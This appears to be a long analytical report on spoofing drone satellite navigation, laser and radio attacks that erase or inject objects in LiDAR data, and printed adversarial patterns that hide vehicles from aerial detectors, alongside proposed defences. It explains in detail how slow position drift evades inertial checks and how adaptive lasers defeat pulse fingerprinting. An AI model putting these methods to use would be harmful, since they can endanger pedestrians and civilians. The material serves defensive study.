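In 2026, Ukrainian drones bound for Russian oil ports repeatedly strayed into NATO countries. One hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant on 25 March. Another exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official said Russian spoofing was diverting the drones. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot one down over Estonia. The next day, members of Lithuania's parliament took shelter as a drone approached.

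Lithuania blames false satellite navigation signals on transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, counted 36 spoofing antennas there, up from three in early 2025. He said they could reach 450 kilometres but did not explain how this was measured. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Lithuania's view that these signals take over a drone's navigation in flight and send it off course. Moscow has often denied interfering with navigation in Europe.

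Kaliningrad is unlikely to be the source of all the false signals. Navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. A transmitter could plausibly reach an airliner 450 kilometres away at an altitude of 10 kilometres, but a drone at 300 metres would drop below the horizon of a transmitter on a 100-metre mast after roughly 110 kilometres. Eastern Estonia is several hundred kilometres from Kaliningrad. If spoofing misled the drones that came down there, the signals more probably came from transmitters closer to the ports.

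It is harder to establish whether Russia steers the drones into NATO territory on purpose. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, says it does, according to Ukrinform's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones toward Baltic states*. In Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026), a Ukrainian spokesman claims to have intelligence of this but does not disclose it. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, treats the drift as a result of Russia's efforts to defend its own territory.

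The defensive explanation needs fewer assumptions. A transmitter that covers a wide area gives many drones the same false position, which scatters them but does not guide each one to a chosen place. At White Sands, precise steering required close tracking of a single aircraft. But pushing a drone roughly westward would take much less precision, so deliberate diversion remains possible.

Spoofing may not explain every case. In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, also lists human or technical errors in setting routes and physical damage from Russian air defences. By his count, the 39 entries happened on 12 days and six drones fell in Estonia, while Ukraine sent thousands against targets nearby. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the border because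 Russia is reluctant to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If the source is right, even a small navigation error could carry a drone over the border.

Investigators often lack the flight path that would show why a drone strayed. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and officials don't know when the drone found wrecked near Aakre in August had arrived. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 to 11 November and that NATO scrambled jets. One of that day's drones crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and Herem has no confirmed explanation for it.

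### Lima, Ukraine's own spoofing system

Ukraine protects Kyiv and other areas with Lima, a network of ground transmitters made by Cascade Systems. When an attack begins, the transmitters send out noise and false positions. Phones in Kyiv may then show their location as Lima, Peru. Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026), an Italian summary of New York Times reporting, describes taxi apps plotting routes across Europe and South America for trips within Kyiv.

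The commander of Night Watch, the Ukrainian unit that operates Lima, says the system can move a weapon's computed position by several kilometres so that missiles fall in fields, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*. The commander, who goes by the name Alchemist, also describes a signal that loads wrong satellite data into a receiver, which may keep using the data after leaving the area.

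In Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026), Alchemist claims that Lima stopped 58 of 59 Kinzhals, Russian ballistic missiles launched from aircraft. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (2026), Cascade claims that Lima also diverted 33 cruise missiles and more than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026. The drone total may include unarmed decoys, which Russia launches alongside its attack drones.

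These numbers come from the manufacturer, the operators and Maksym Skoretskyi, the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's ground forces, who supports the Kinzhal figure. Il Post notes that international media have not verified the numbers. RNTF, a foundation that promotes alternatives to satellite navigation, warns in *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) that governments sometimes spread misinformation in wartime.

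There is some supporting evidence. Night Watch gave the Kyiv Independent a video of a crash site, and the unit found the remains of a Kinzhal that the air force had listed as lost. But weapons also miss for ordinary reasons. A convincing estimate of Lima's effect would require comparing how often the same types of missile hit targets inside and outside its coverage over the same period. Lima probably works against many weapons, but without that comparison its success rate is unknown.

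In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine develops cheaper alternative to Patriot*, Skoretskyi says a glide bomb only has to miss by about 20 metres for its target to survive, but warns that diverted drones and missiles still fall and can cause damage. In Trench Art's *Ukrainians erected an invisible wall*, Alchemist says one missile drifted into Poland. Ukraine's defence can therefore send a Russian weapon into a NATO country, as Russia's may be doing with Ukrainian drones.

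### The right kind of object in the wrong place

Suppose a drone is flying to a Russian fuel depot, using a camera and a classifier trained to recognise fuel tanks. Spoofed signals divert it over Latvia, where its camera picks up a different fuel depot. The classifier labels this depot correctly with high confidence, and the drone attacks it.

Nobody has shown that the Latvian depot was hit in this way. Some European officials wondered whether the stray drones had picked their own targets, but Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, said the two drones that investigators examined were not of that type (Schifrin and Kopelev, *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*). The example still shows why recognition alone cannot confirm a target. A classifier identifies the kind of object in view, while the decision to attack usually concerns one particular object.

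The error also spreads to everything that the drone locates. A camera or radar measures where an object is relative to the drone, and the computer adds this to the drone's own position:

target position = own position + measured offset

If a drone's estimate of its own position is off by 2 kilometres, every target position it calculates is off by the same distance in the same direction. When the software checks those positions against a list of protected sites stored as coordinates, it may look up an empty field while the camera is pointing at a hospital. Adding radar to the camera would not expose the mistake, because both sensors rely on the same spoofed receiver and would place the object at the same false coordinates. The second alarm in the missile-warning example was worth little for the same reason, since it shared a common cause with the first.

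### Protecting the signal

With signal authentication, the satellite adds a cryptographic signature to its signal, and the receiver rejects any signal without a valid one. Shepard and colleagues recommended this for civilian GPS in 2012. Proposals at the time left about five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal, long enough for a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour to cover 15 kilometres. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering a public authentication service in 2025.

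A signature proves that a message came from a satellite, but an attacker can still record the message and rebroadcast it after a delay. Because the receiver calculates distance from the signal's travel time, a genuine message that arrives late can give a false position. Receivers need additional timing checks to detect this. Authentication also does not prevent jamming, which can force a weapon to rely on whatever backup its designers chose.

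Directional antennas can counter spoofing because genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while those of a single spoofer arrive from one direction. An array of small antennas can identify the direction of the false signals and suppress them. Russia fits such arrays to many of its long-range weapons. The Kyiv Independent reports that until recently a spoofer could defeat an array only by using more transmitters than the array had elements, but that Chinese developers then sold Russia mathematical models that overcame this approach.

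According to Alchemist, Lima now prevents the arrays from detecting where the false signals come from, and 32 stations are enough to cut off Kinzhal missiles. NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how Night Watch and Cascade examine the wreckage of Russian weapons to find ways around newer antennas. An array that rejects current false signals may therefore fail to reject new ones a few months later.

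### Finding the position another way

A drone can use a camera to find its position without satellite signals. Some systems match the view below against stored images of the ground. Others use a method called optical flow, which calculates the drone's speed from how the ground appears to move between frames. Both need a clear view with enough detail, so darkness, cloud, snow and open water make them less reliable.

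Cameras can also be deceived. Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, manipulated the surroundings of two consumer drones so that their optical flow sensors reported false motion. As a defence, they combined many separate motion estimates and discarded those that disagreed with the rest. An attacker would usually have to be near the drone's path to do this, which is harder than transmitting a radio signal over a wide area.

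Drones can also use ground-based radio navigation. Russia's Chayka stations send much stronger signals than satellites do, and RNTF says both sides in Ukraine use them for some purposes. A drone with more navigation sources is harder to mislead, as long as the attacker has not corrupted too many of them.

A second source of navigation data does not protect a weapon that does not use it. According to the Kyiv Independent, Russian weapons from attack drones to Kinzhal missiles can navigate by tracking their own motion or by sight, but they default to satellite navigation whenever it is available. Spoofing exploits this default by supplying false signals that the weapon accepts as satellite navigation.

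### Why a slow drift gets past the inertial check

Nearly every drone carries inertial sensors, and a false radio signal cannot affect them directly. The navigation computer uses them to predict where the drone should be, and then tests the satellite measurement against the prediction:

scaled residual = (measured position − predicted position) ÷ expected error

Suppose the expected error is 5 metres and the system raises an alarm when the scaled residual (the distance between the measured and predicted positions, divided by the expected error) exceeds 3. A measurement 12 metres from the prediction gives 2.4 and passes, while one 40 metres away gives 8 and triggers the alarm.

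A careful spoofer shifts the false position gradually. If a check allows a drift of 0.5 metres per second, the false position can move 300 metres in ten minutes. It would take 40 seconds to move 20 metres, which Skoretskyi considers enough to save a target from a glide bomb.

The test misses the drift because each accepted measurement also shifts the next prediction. With *K* at 0.2 and one update per second, the estimate from the simple Kalman filter described earlier follows a false position that moves by 0.5 metres a second, and the gap between measurement and prediction settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5 metres. The scaled residual stays at about 0.5, no matter how far off course the drone has gone.

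One remedy is to average many readings and look for a small gap that persists. Random errors partly cancel out, so the expected error of the average of *n* independent readings is 5 ÷ √*n* metres. After 36 readings, it is about 0.83 metres. A steady gap of 2.5 metres is three times as large, which is enough for an alarm. By that time, the false position has moved about 18 metres.

But the spoofer can slow the drift. At 0.05 metres per second, the gap shrinks to 0.25 metres and the same test needs 3,600 readings, which take an hour. By then the false position has moved 180 metres. A slower drift therefore moves the position further before triggering the alarm, if the flight lasts long enough. Real satellite errors also persist from one second to the next, so averaging removes them more slowly than this calculation assumes.

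Another remedy is to keep a separate prediction that satellite measurements never correct. A slow drift then shows up as a growing disagreement, but so do the errors of the inertial sensors. Kyiv Post reports around 2,000 metres of error per 100 kilometres for weapons that have lost satellite navigation. At 180 kilometres an hour, that is about 1 metre per second, twice the spoofer's 0.5 metres per second. A check strict enough to catch the spoofer would therefore often raise false alarms. More accurate inertial sensors reduce this error, and an occasional fix from a camera resets it.

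### What trained detectors add

Researchers have also trained models to recognise the effects of spoofing in flight data. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study at East Texas A&M University that used records of 96 real flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks supplied a single false location, and others coordinates that changed over time. The researchers held out 22 entire flights for testing, so the models could not score well by recognising flights from their training data.

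Researchers compared eight models using only information on how the drone moved, with no GPS data. The models already trained on large collections of other time series did best. One of these, Chronos, was given ten consecutive readings and scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct.

That score depends on how common spoofing is. If both shares were 97.5 per cent, and the test data had the same mix as the 96 flights, the model would raise a false alarm on about 3 per cent of normal stretches. At that rate, roughly 97 of every 100 alarms would be false in a place where only 1 stretch in 1,000 is spoofed. Over Kyiv during an attack, the same alarm would nearly always be right. The researchers have so far worked only with recorded flights, and they plan to run the checks in the air next.

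Short time windows also work better for detecting sudden attacks than slow ones. A detector in Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Securing GNSS with AI* examines five seconds of motion at a time. Its developers tested it on false offsets of 10 to 100 metres, but a drift of 0.5 metres per second adds only 2.5 metres in five seconds. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* (Chen, Zhou and Xue, 2026) adds a test for gradual trends to detect drift. In experiments on a four-rotor drone, this test cut the detection time from 119 steps to 39, though the drone still follows the false data until the attack is detected.

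Once a drone detects spoofing, it needs another way to navigate. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, simulated drones under spoofing patterns like those now seen around the world, the most common of which are false circular tracks. Some patterns caused crashes, and a heading source that did not depend on satellites helped prevent them.

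A police helicopter that loses its reliable position can land, but an armed drone may be over a town, and it also needs a position to turn back. Its designers could keep the warhead disarmed until a source independent of the satellites confirms the location, which would reduce the danger to people under the false route. But the enemy could then protect a target by blocking that confirmation, so a commander who wants the strike to succeed may reject this rule.

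## Laser attacks that erase objects from LiDAR data

A laser aimed at a LiDAR sensor can falsify the sensor's data about what is in front of it. Researchers first used lasers to add false objects to the data, and later learned to erase real cars and pedestrians. Erasure is more dangerous for a vehicle that uses the sensor to avoid them. Nearly all of this work concerns self-driving cars, and one group at Keio University in Japan contributed to most of the recent attacks and several of the defences.

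### How a false delay moves a point

The common type of LiDAR fires a short laser pulse and times the echo:

distance = *c* × delay ÷ 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, and dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. An object 30 metres away returns an echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If the receiver registers a pulse at 300 nanoseconds instead, the point moves 15 metres further away.

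After a LiDAR fires each laser pulse, its receiver accepts light for a fixed time. In the Velodyne VLP-16, the model that most early studies attacked, this window lasts about 667 nanoseconds, long enough for an echo to return from 100 metres away, according to Cao, Zhou and colleagues in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). Another laser of the same wavelength can send a pulse into the window, and a basic LiDAR cannot distinguish it from an echo because it measures only when light arrives and how strong it is. If several pulses arrive in the window, the LiDAR generally keeps the strongest. This favours the attacker, whose laser shines straight into the receiver, while an object scatters the LiDAR's light in all directions and returns only a little of it.

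### Adding points and removing them

Removal attacks displace or delete the points on a real object until the software no longer detects it, while injection attacks add false points until the software detects one that isn't there. Injection requires more control because the attacker has to decide where each point will appear, which means knowing when the LiDAR will fire in each direction. To erase an object, the attacker only has to corrupt the true measurements, and it hardly matters where the points end up.

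The first injection attack, in 2015, caught the LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. A relayed pulse always arrives later than an echo from the attacker's position would, so the false point can't appear closer than the attacker. Later spoofers avoided this limit by targeting the LiDAR's next pulse instead. Older LiDARs fire in a fixed rhythm, so a spoofer that has detected it can make its own pulse arrive before an echo from its position would. The false point then appears between the attacker and the victim.

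At first, these phantoms had too few points to pass as obstacles. A spoofer from 2017 produced about 10 false points. Cao and colleagues raised this to about 100, of which 60 were reliable, and added the points to recorded data from real drives. They tried 100 angles and 100 random shapes against the detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, but produced no false obstacles. They then used full knowledge of the neural network to compute patterns that it would detect as an obstacle just ahead, and about 75 per cent of the attempts succeeded. In Apollo's simulator, the phantoms made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car stuck at a junction. These results depended on knowing the software's internals, and the researchers did not test the laser on a moving car.

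More powerful equipment later made the computed patterns unnecessary. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports injecting up to 200 stable points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000, enough to draw a recognisable car or person. They tested nine LiDAR models but could draw chosen shapes only on the VLP-16, because each of the others had at least one feature that spoiled the timing.

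### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have two such features, which manufacturers introduced to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another. Timing randomisation varies the moment of each shot, so an attacker cannot predict it. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs separated by a random interval, and the receiver accepts only pairs with the right interval.

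Randomisation prevented the Keio group and its American partners from creating phantom objects, but they could still remove real ones. Their high-frequency removal attack floods the LiDAR with rapid pulses without matching its timing. On nearly every shot, the LiDAR detects an attack pulse instead of the echo, so the points scatter to random distances. In an outdoor demonstration, Sato and colleagues hid five cars from one of Apollo's detectors.

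This is technically jamming, but it is harder to notice than radio jamming because the LiDAR still returns normal points everywhere outside the attacked sector. Within that sector, the software receives a patch of scattered points where the pedestrian should be.

Fingerprinting worked much better, and the flood of pulses got past it only about 2 per cent of the time. The receiver has to allow a small tolerance around the correct interval, and a rapid train of pulses will sometimes contain a matching pair by luck:

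chance of a match ≈ tolerance ÷ spacing of the attack pulses (at most 1)

If the attack pulses are 50 times as far apart as the tolerance, they get through on about 2 per cent of shots. More frequent pulses would match more often, but they overheat the attacking laser and weaken it until the real echo is stronger. Manufacturers can't easily lengthen the fingerprint, because more pulses per measurement need more laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, and using power for authentication shortens the LiDAR's range.

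### Erasing a pedestrian in front of a moving car

In 2025, much the same team (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) presented a way around the fingerprints in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their adaptive version of the removal attack fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden. The attacking laser is off for most of each scan, so it stays cool and can fire more than 25 times as fast without losing too much power. The attacker needs to know the scan's timing only roughly, and can work it out by detecting the LiDAR's own light.

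Indoors, the adaptive attack removed 96 per cent of the points in a 20-degree sector on one fingerprinted LiDAR model and 100 per cent on another. The older attack had removed at most 20 per cent. Outdoors, the adaptive attack hid a stationary car 12 metres from the LiDAR in 98 per cent of cases over 15 seconds. On one of the two models, the effect weakened quickly in wider sectors because the laser had less time to cool.

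Earlier attacks had worked only on stationary or very slow targets. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres, and a LiDAR on a car roof is far too small to pick out in an ordinary camera image. The team located it by its infrared light, an idea they took from military systems that track aircraft by their heat. A LiDAR must emit light to work, so anyone with the right camera can always find it.

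For the main test, the researchers rented a private road. The spoofer stood 2 metres from the lane, and a pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the spoofer. A person drove the car towards them at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed, while the spoofer aimed at the car's roof-mounted LiDAR from up to 110 metres away. The researchers checked whether detection software could find the pedestrian in the LiDAR data. They ran the older attack against the Livox Horizon, which they did not identify as fingerprinted, and the adaptive attack against the fingerprinted Hesai AT128. The results at 60 km/h were as follows.

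| Distance from car to pedestrian | Older attack: success | Pedestrian detected with no attack | Adaptive attack: success | Pedestrian detected with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

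A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The older attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was that close to the hidden object, and higher speeds did not weaken it. A half-second delay before braking would add 8 metres, so an attacker could stop the attack even earlier and still cause a collision.

Between 20 and 30 metres, the adaptive attack succeeded half the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51 per cent of cases without an attack. If a success is any frame in which the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack had no measurable effect at that distance. Sato and colleagues blame the poor result on their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire. They suggest predicting the timing from earlier scans, but did not test this.

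The gap between 96 and 50 per cent matters more than it appears to, because a car gets several chances to detect the pedestrian. The car covers the stretch from 30 to 20 metres in 0.6 seconds, enough time for six scans by a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. If each scan is independent, an attack that succeeds 96 per cent of the time hides the pedestrian in all six scans about 78 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time does so less than 2 per cent of the time. These figures are not crash probabilities, since a tracker may ignore a single detection.

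A separate test used a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its LiDAR was an older model with a predictable scan. With no attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock-up the size of an SUV. Under the older removal attack, it drove into the mock-up at 5 km/h. When the team instead injected a false wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, it stopped and remained stationary for as long as the attack lasted. Autoware detected obstacles from the LiDAR alone in these tests, so the results don't show what a vehicle that also checked a camera or radar would have done.

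No single run combined high speed, software control and a LiDAR that fingerprints its pulses. The spoofer could turn only from side to side, so the set-up assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known, constant height. The spoofer could also follow only one LiDAR at a time. Even so, the tests show that a roadside attacker can keep a laser on a fast car for long enough to be dangerous, which many people had doubted.

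### Adding strength to the fingerprint

The Keio group has also developed a defence that works inside the sensor. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a prototype LiDAR chip designed to randomise both the interval between the two pulses and their relative strength. The receiver accepts a pair only if it passes two tests:

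- The measured interval is within a small tolerance of the interval sent.
- The measured ratio of strengths, first pulse to second, is within a small tolerance of the ratio sent.

Pulses return weaker than they were sent, but the ratio of their strengths stays the same. If the LiDAR sends pulses with strengths 5 and 3, and a dark coat returns one millionth of each, the ratio of the echoes is still 5 to 3. An attacker who fires fast enough to match any interval between pulses must now match a random ratio as well. The calculation fails if the attacking laser is bright enough to saturate the receiver, because a saturated receiver no longer measures strength correctly.

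The researchers attacked the prototype while a pedestrian stood 40 metres away. Without the new check, every measurement failed and the pedestrian disappeared from the data. With the check, 73 per cent of the measurements survived and the pedestrian reappeared. That is probably enough for detection, since in the road tests the attack had to remove about 95 per cent of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

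The experiment is not yet a working defence, however. The researchers scanned the scene twice under attack, once with a stronger laser and once with a weaker one, and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip did not authenticate anything in real time. They worked indoors and tried only the older attack, and nobody knows how well the check would resist the adaptive attack that defeats existing fingerprints.

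An attacker can also still relay the LiDAR's own pulses. A relayed pair has the right interval and ratio because the LiDAR set both. Signed satellite navigation messages are also vulnerable to relaying. A relay cannot make an object appear closer than the relaying device, but it could in principle make a real object appear further away.

### Recovering an echo from the raw signal

Rejecting a false pulse does not always recover the true one. A LiDAR normally keeps only the strongest peak in the full waveform, the raw record of light strength throughout the receive window. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, showed that the true echo often survives in the full waveform.

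Many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once, each with its own receiver. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same attack pulses at the same moments. The true echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different spot. Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network to use this difference to identify and mask the attack pulses. Subtracting the average signal worked much less well because it left some attack pulses behind and weakened the real echoes.

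They trained the network entirely on simulated attacks, then tested it on a real LiDAR that they and a large supplier had modified to output the full waveform. With the older attack running, the detectors found almost nothing. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73 per cent in driving scenes at up to about 30 km/h. (The 73 per cent refers to vehicles, while the figure for the chip refers to individual measurements.) On a powerful graphics card, the network ran fast enough for driving, but a small drone could not easily carry such a card.

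Like the chip, the network has not been tested against the adaptive attack on a real sensor. It would also have nothing to recover if an attacking laser completely saturated the receiver.

### Checks on the finished point cloud

Most proposed defences work later, on the finished point cloud. They use the fact that a phantom rarely obeys the physical rules that apply to a solid object:

- An occlusion check looks for laser points behind the object, where a solid body should have blocked the beam.
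- A shadow check looks for the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it in the data.
- A motion check compares the object with its past. A real car drives into view, while a phantom may appear from nowhere a few metres ahead.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tested a motion check on recorded drives. The check detected more than 98 per cent of the false cars inserted into 362 frames. But each false car lasted for only one frame, which is the easiest case for a check that relies on an object having no past. An attacker who kept up a phantom from further away would give it a history. The test also assumed at most 200 false points, and attackers have become stronger since then.

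These checks are much less useful against removal attacks because they examine only objects that the detector has reported, and it does not report an erased pedestrian. A motion check could raise an alarm when a tracked object suddenly vanishes, but not when the attack begins before the object is first detected, because the object was never tracked.

The software can look for traces of the attack instead. The older and adaptive attacks both leave an unusual random scatter of points, which Sato and colleagues think software could detect fairly easily. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes sudden changes in the density of points as a common sign of jamming. But once the LiDAR has discarded the raw signal, the software can detect an attack without being able to identify what it is hiding. This is Nonaka and colleagues' main argument for putting the defence in the sensor.

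An alarm is still useful if the vehicle treats the affected sector as unknown rather than empty, as a missile warning system would treat the area covered by a failed radar. The vehicle can then slow down. Sato and colleagues recommend this approach, though they call safe recovery an open problem.

Better detection software is not a general solution. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated removal and injection attacks on nine detectors, using the removal rates from the road study. Detectors that did well on ordinary driving data also tended to resist removal, but they were more easily fooled by injected cars. The researchers attribute this to a common training method that pastes recorded objects into other scenes. The fake cars in the test were made the same way, so the training may have taught the detectors to accept this kind of fake.

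Some attacks distort a machine's estimate of its own position rather than its detection of the objects around it. A drone without satellite navigation can track its position by matching successive LiDAR scans. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected false points into the scans to make the computed position wrong. They also built a defence that compares the movement computed from the LiDAR with that measured by inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. It detected the attack and reduced the drift. This is closer to independent confirmation than a check within the point cloud, because the attacker could have altered any of the data there.

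### Attacks that bypass the optics

Attackers can also disrupt LiDAR with radio waves instead of lasers. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed radio-frequency interference at five commercial LiDARs, whose internal wiring picked it up like an antenna. Interference in the receiving circuit of a VLP-16 produced more than 16,000 false points. Disrupting the sensors that monitor a LiDAR's temperature and voltage could make the LiDAR discard valid data as faulty.

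In tests with a car moving at less than 10 km/h, the interference hid the attacker's vehicle in 87 per cent of frames when the attacker followed the car, and in 84 per cent when the attacker waited at the roadside. It needed no precise aim, but it hid objects at a distance of no more than 5.5 metres. At 30 to 50 centimetres, it shut down two of the models, which stayed off until someone restarted them, whereas the effect of a laser attack ends when the laser is turned off.

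A pulse fingerprint does not protect against interference that makes the LiDAR register a fault in its own hardware. The remedies are mostly shielding and filters, which add cost. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors can also make false objects appear in LiDAR data, or hide real ones, without any electronics.

### What carries over to military laser sensors

None of these experiments used a military sensor. But any weapon that measures distance by the delay of a laser pulse has the same basic weakness, because nothing physically prevents another laser from sending light into the receive window. Armed drones that carry commercial LiDARs would have the weaknesses of those models.

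The layout of the road test also resembles a likely use in war. The spoofer was 10 metres from the person it was hiding, and a defender could place one that close to a parked launcher. The defender would not need to know in advance when a drone was coming, because the spoofer would detect the drone's laser.

Distance and movement would make the attack harder. A one-degree aiming error misses by 17 metres at 1 kilometre, ten times as much as in the road test. A drone also changes height, so the spoofer would have to turn up and down as well as sideways. The adaptive attack relies on a scan that returns to the same direction at regular intervals, and a sensor that fires only occasionally would give the attacker little to predict.

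The studies of cars don't show how well military sensors authenticate their pulses, how narrow their receivers' field of view is, or which wavelengths they reject. Some military sensors may instead use a LiDAR that emits a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares the returning light with the light it emits. This design is naturally resistant to light from other lasers, but Nonaka and colleagues say its cost has kept it out of most cars. Cost would also matter for a cheap attack drone, though perhaps less for an expensive missile.

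A weapon may also be unable to slow down, which is the safest response for a car. A drone that loses part of its LiDAR data can turn away if it notices in time, but a munition in the last second of its dive cannot. Its designers face the same dilemma as with a blocked position fix. If the weapon aborts when a sector is blinded, a defender with a laser can protect a legitimate target, but if it continues, it may strike without detecting civilians nearby.

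## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial image recognition

An adversarial pattern can be a printed sheet on a car roof. It needs no power supply and emits no signal for the other side to detect, whereas a laser attack on a LiDAR works only while someone keeps the laser aimed and running. The camera works normally and takes an accurate picture, but the neural network processing it gives a low score to a car that any person would recognise. Researchers have done this outdoors with real cars. They used only a few vehicles, filmed from low altitude, and knew the inner workings of the detectors they attacked, so people disagree about how far the results apply to war.

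### How a computer finds the pattern

A detector learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker can use the same mathematics to adjust the colours of a pattern while leaving the detector unchanged. For each pixel of the pattern, a computer calculates which slight change of colour would lower the detector's score for the car. It makes all these changes at once, then repeats the process many times.

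A pattern computed for one photograph would probably fail as soon as the camera moved, so the attacker looks for one that works on average over many photographs and viewing conditions. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimise a quantity that amounts to this:

average over *x* and *t* of *S*(*P*, *x*, *t*) + δ × NPS(*P*) + γ × TV(*P*)

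- *P* is the pattern, a grid of coloured pixels.
- *x* is a photograph with cars in it.
- *t* is a random change to the pattern's size, angle, brightness or contrast, which stands in for different camera positions and lighting.
- *S*(*P*, *x*, *t*) is the highest score that the detector gives to anything in the photograph after the computer has pasted in the changed pattern. The score, called objectness, runs from 0 to 1 and expresses the detector's confidence that it has found an object.
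- NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour that a printer can produce.
- TV, total variation, adds up the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a smooth pattern and high for a speckled one.
- δ and γ are weights that set how much printability and smoothness count against a low score.

Woo and Lee varied γ to see how much smoothness matters. In tests on a computer, a pattern made with no smoothness penalty lowered the detector's score by 33 per cent, and the best setting lowered it by 81 per cent. The heaviest penalty produced an almost uniform colour, which still lowered the score by 47 per cent.

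### The best pattern on screen was not the best outdoors

The tests used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. It processes a picture in a single pass and gives each possible object an explicit objectness score. Woo and Lee chose it partly because the attack lowers that score, which is also the one they measure. They trained it further on overhead pictures of cars, then tried three placements of the printed pattern: a sheet on the roof, three strips around the car, and two strips along its sides.

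On screen, they measured the average score reduction:

score reduction = average of (*s* − *s*′) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is a car's score in a photograph, and *s*′ is its score in the same photograph with the pattern added. Nobody can film exactly the same moment outdoors with and without a printed sheet, so the outdoor measure compares two sets of video frames:

score ratio = average score with the pattern ÷ average score without it

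A strong attack has a high score reduction and a low score ratio, but the two are not exact opposites. If a pattern lowers a car's score from 0.9 to 0.09 in one frame and from 0.3 to 0.27 in another, the reductions are 90 and 10 per cent, which average 50 per cent. But the average score falls from 0.6 to 0.18, a ratio of 0.3, which is equivalent to a reduction of 70 per cent.

Woo and Lee attribute their outdoor scores to an earlier experiment, so only their on-screen results are new. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patterns of the same design and placed them on or around real cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table compares the two placements on the side street. Its outdoor figures are for two parked cars in sunlight, the only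 conditions in which the team tested both.

| Placement | Score reduction on screen (Woo and Lee) | Detection precision on screen (56% with no pattern) | Score ratio outdoors (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 72.59% | 6.0% | 0.251 and 0.285 |
| Three strips around the car | 85.51% | 7.5% | 0.429 and 0.748 |
| Two strips at the sides | 67.43% | 10.9% | No test |

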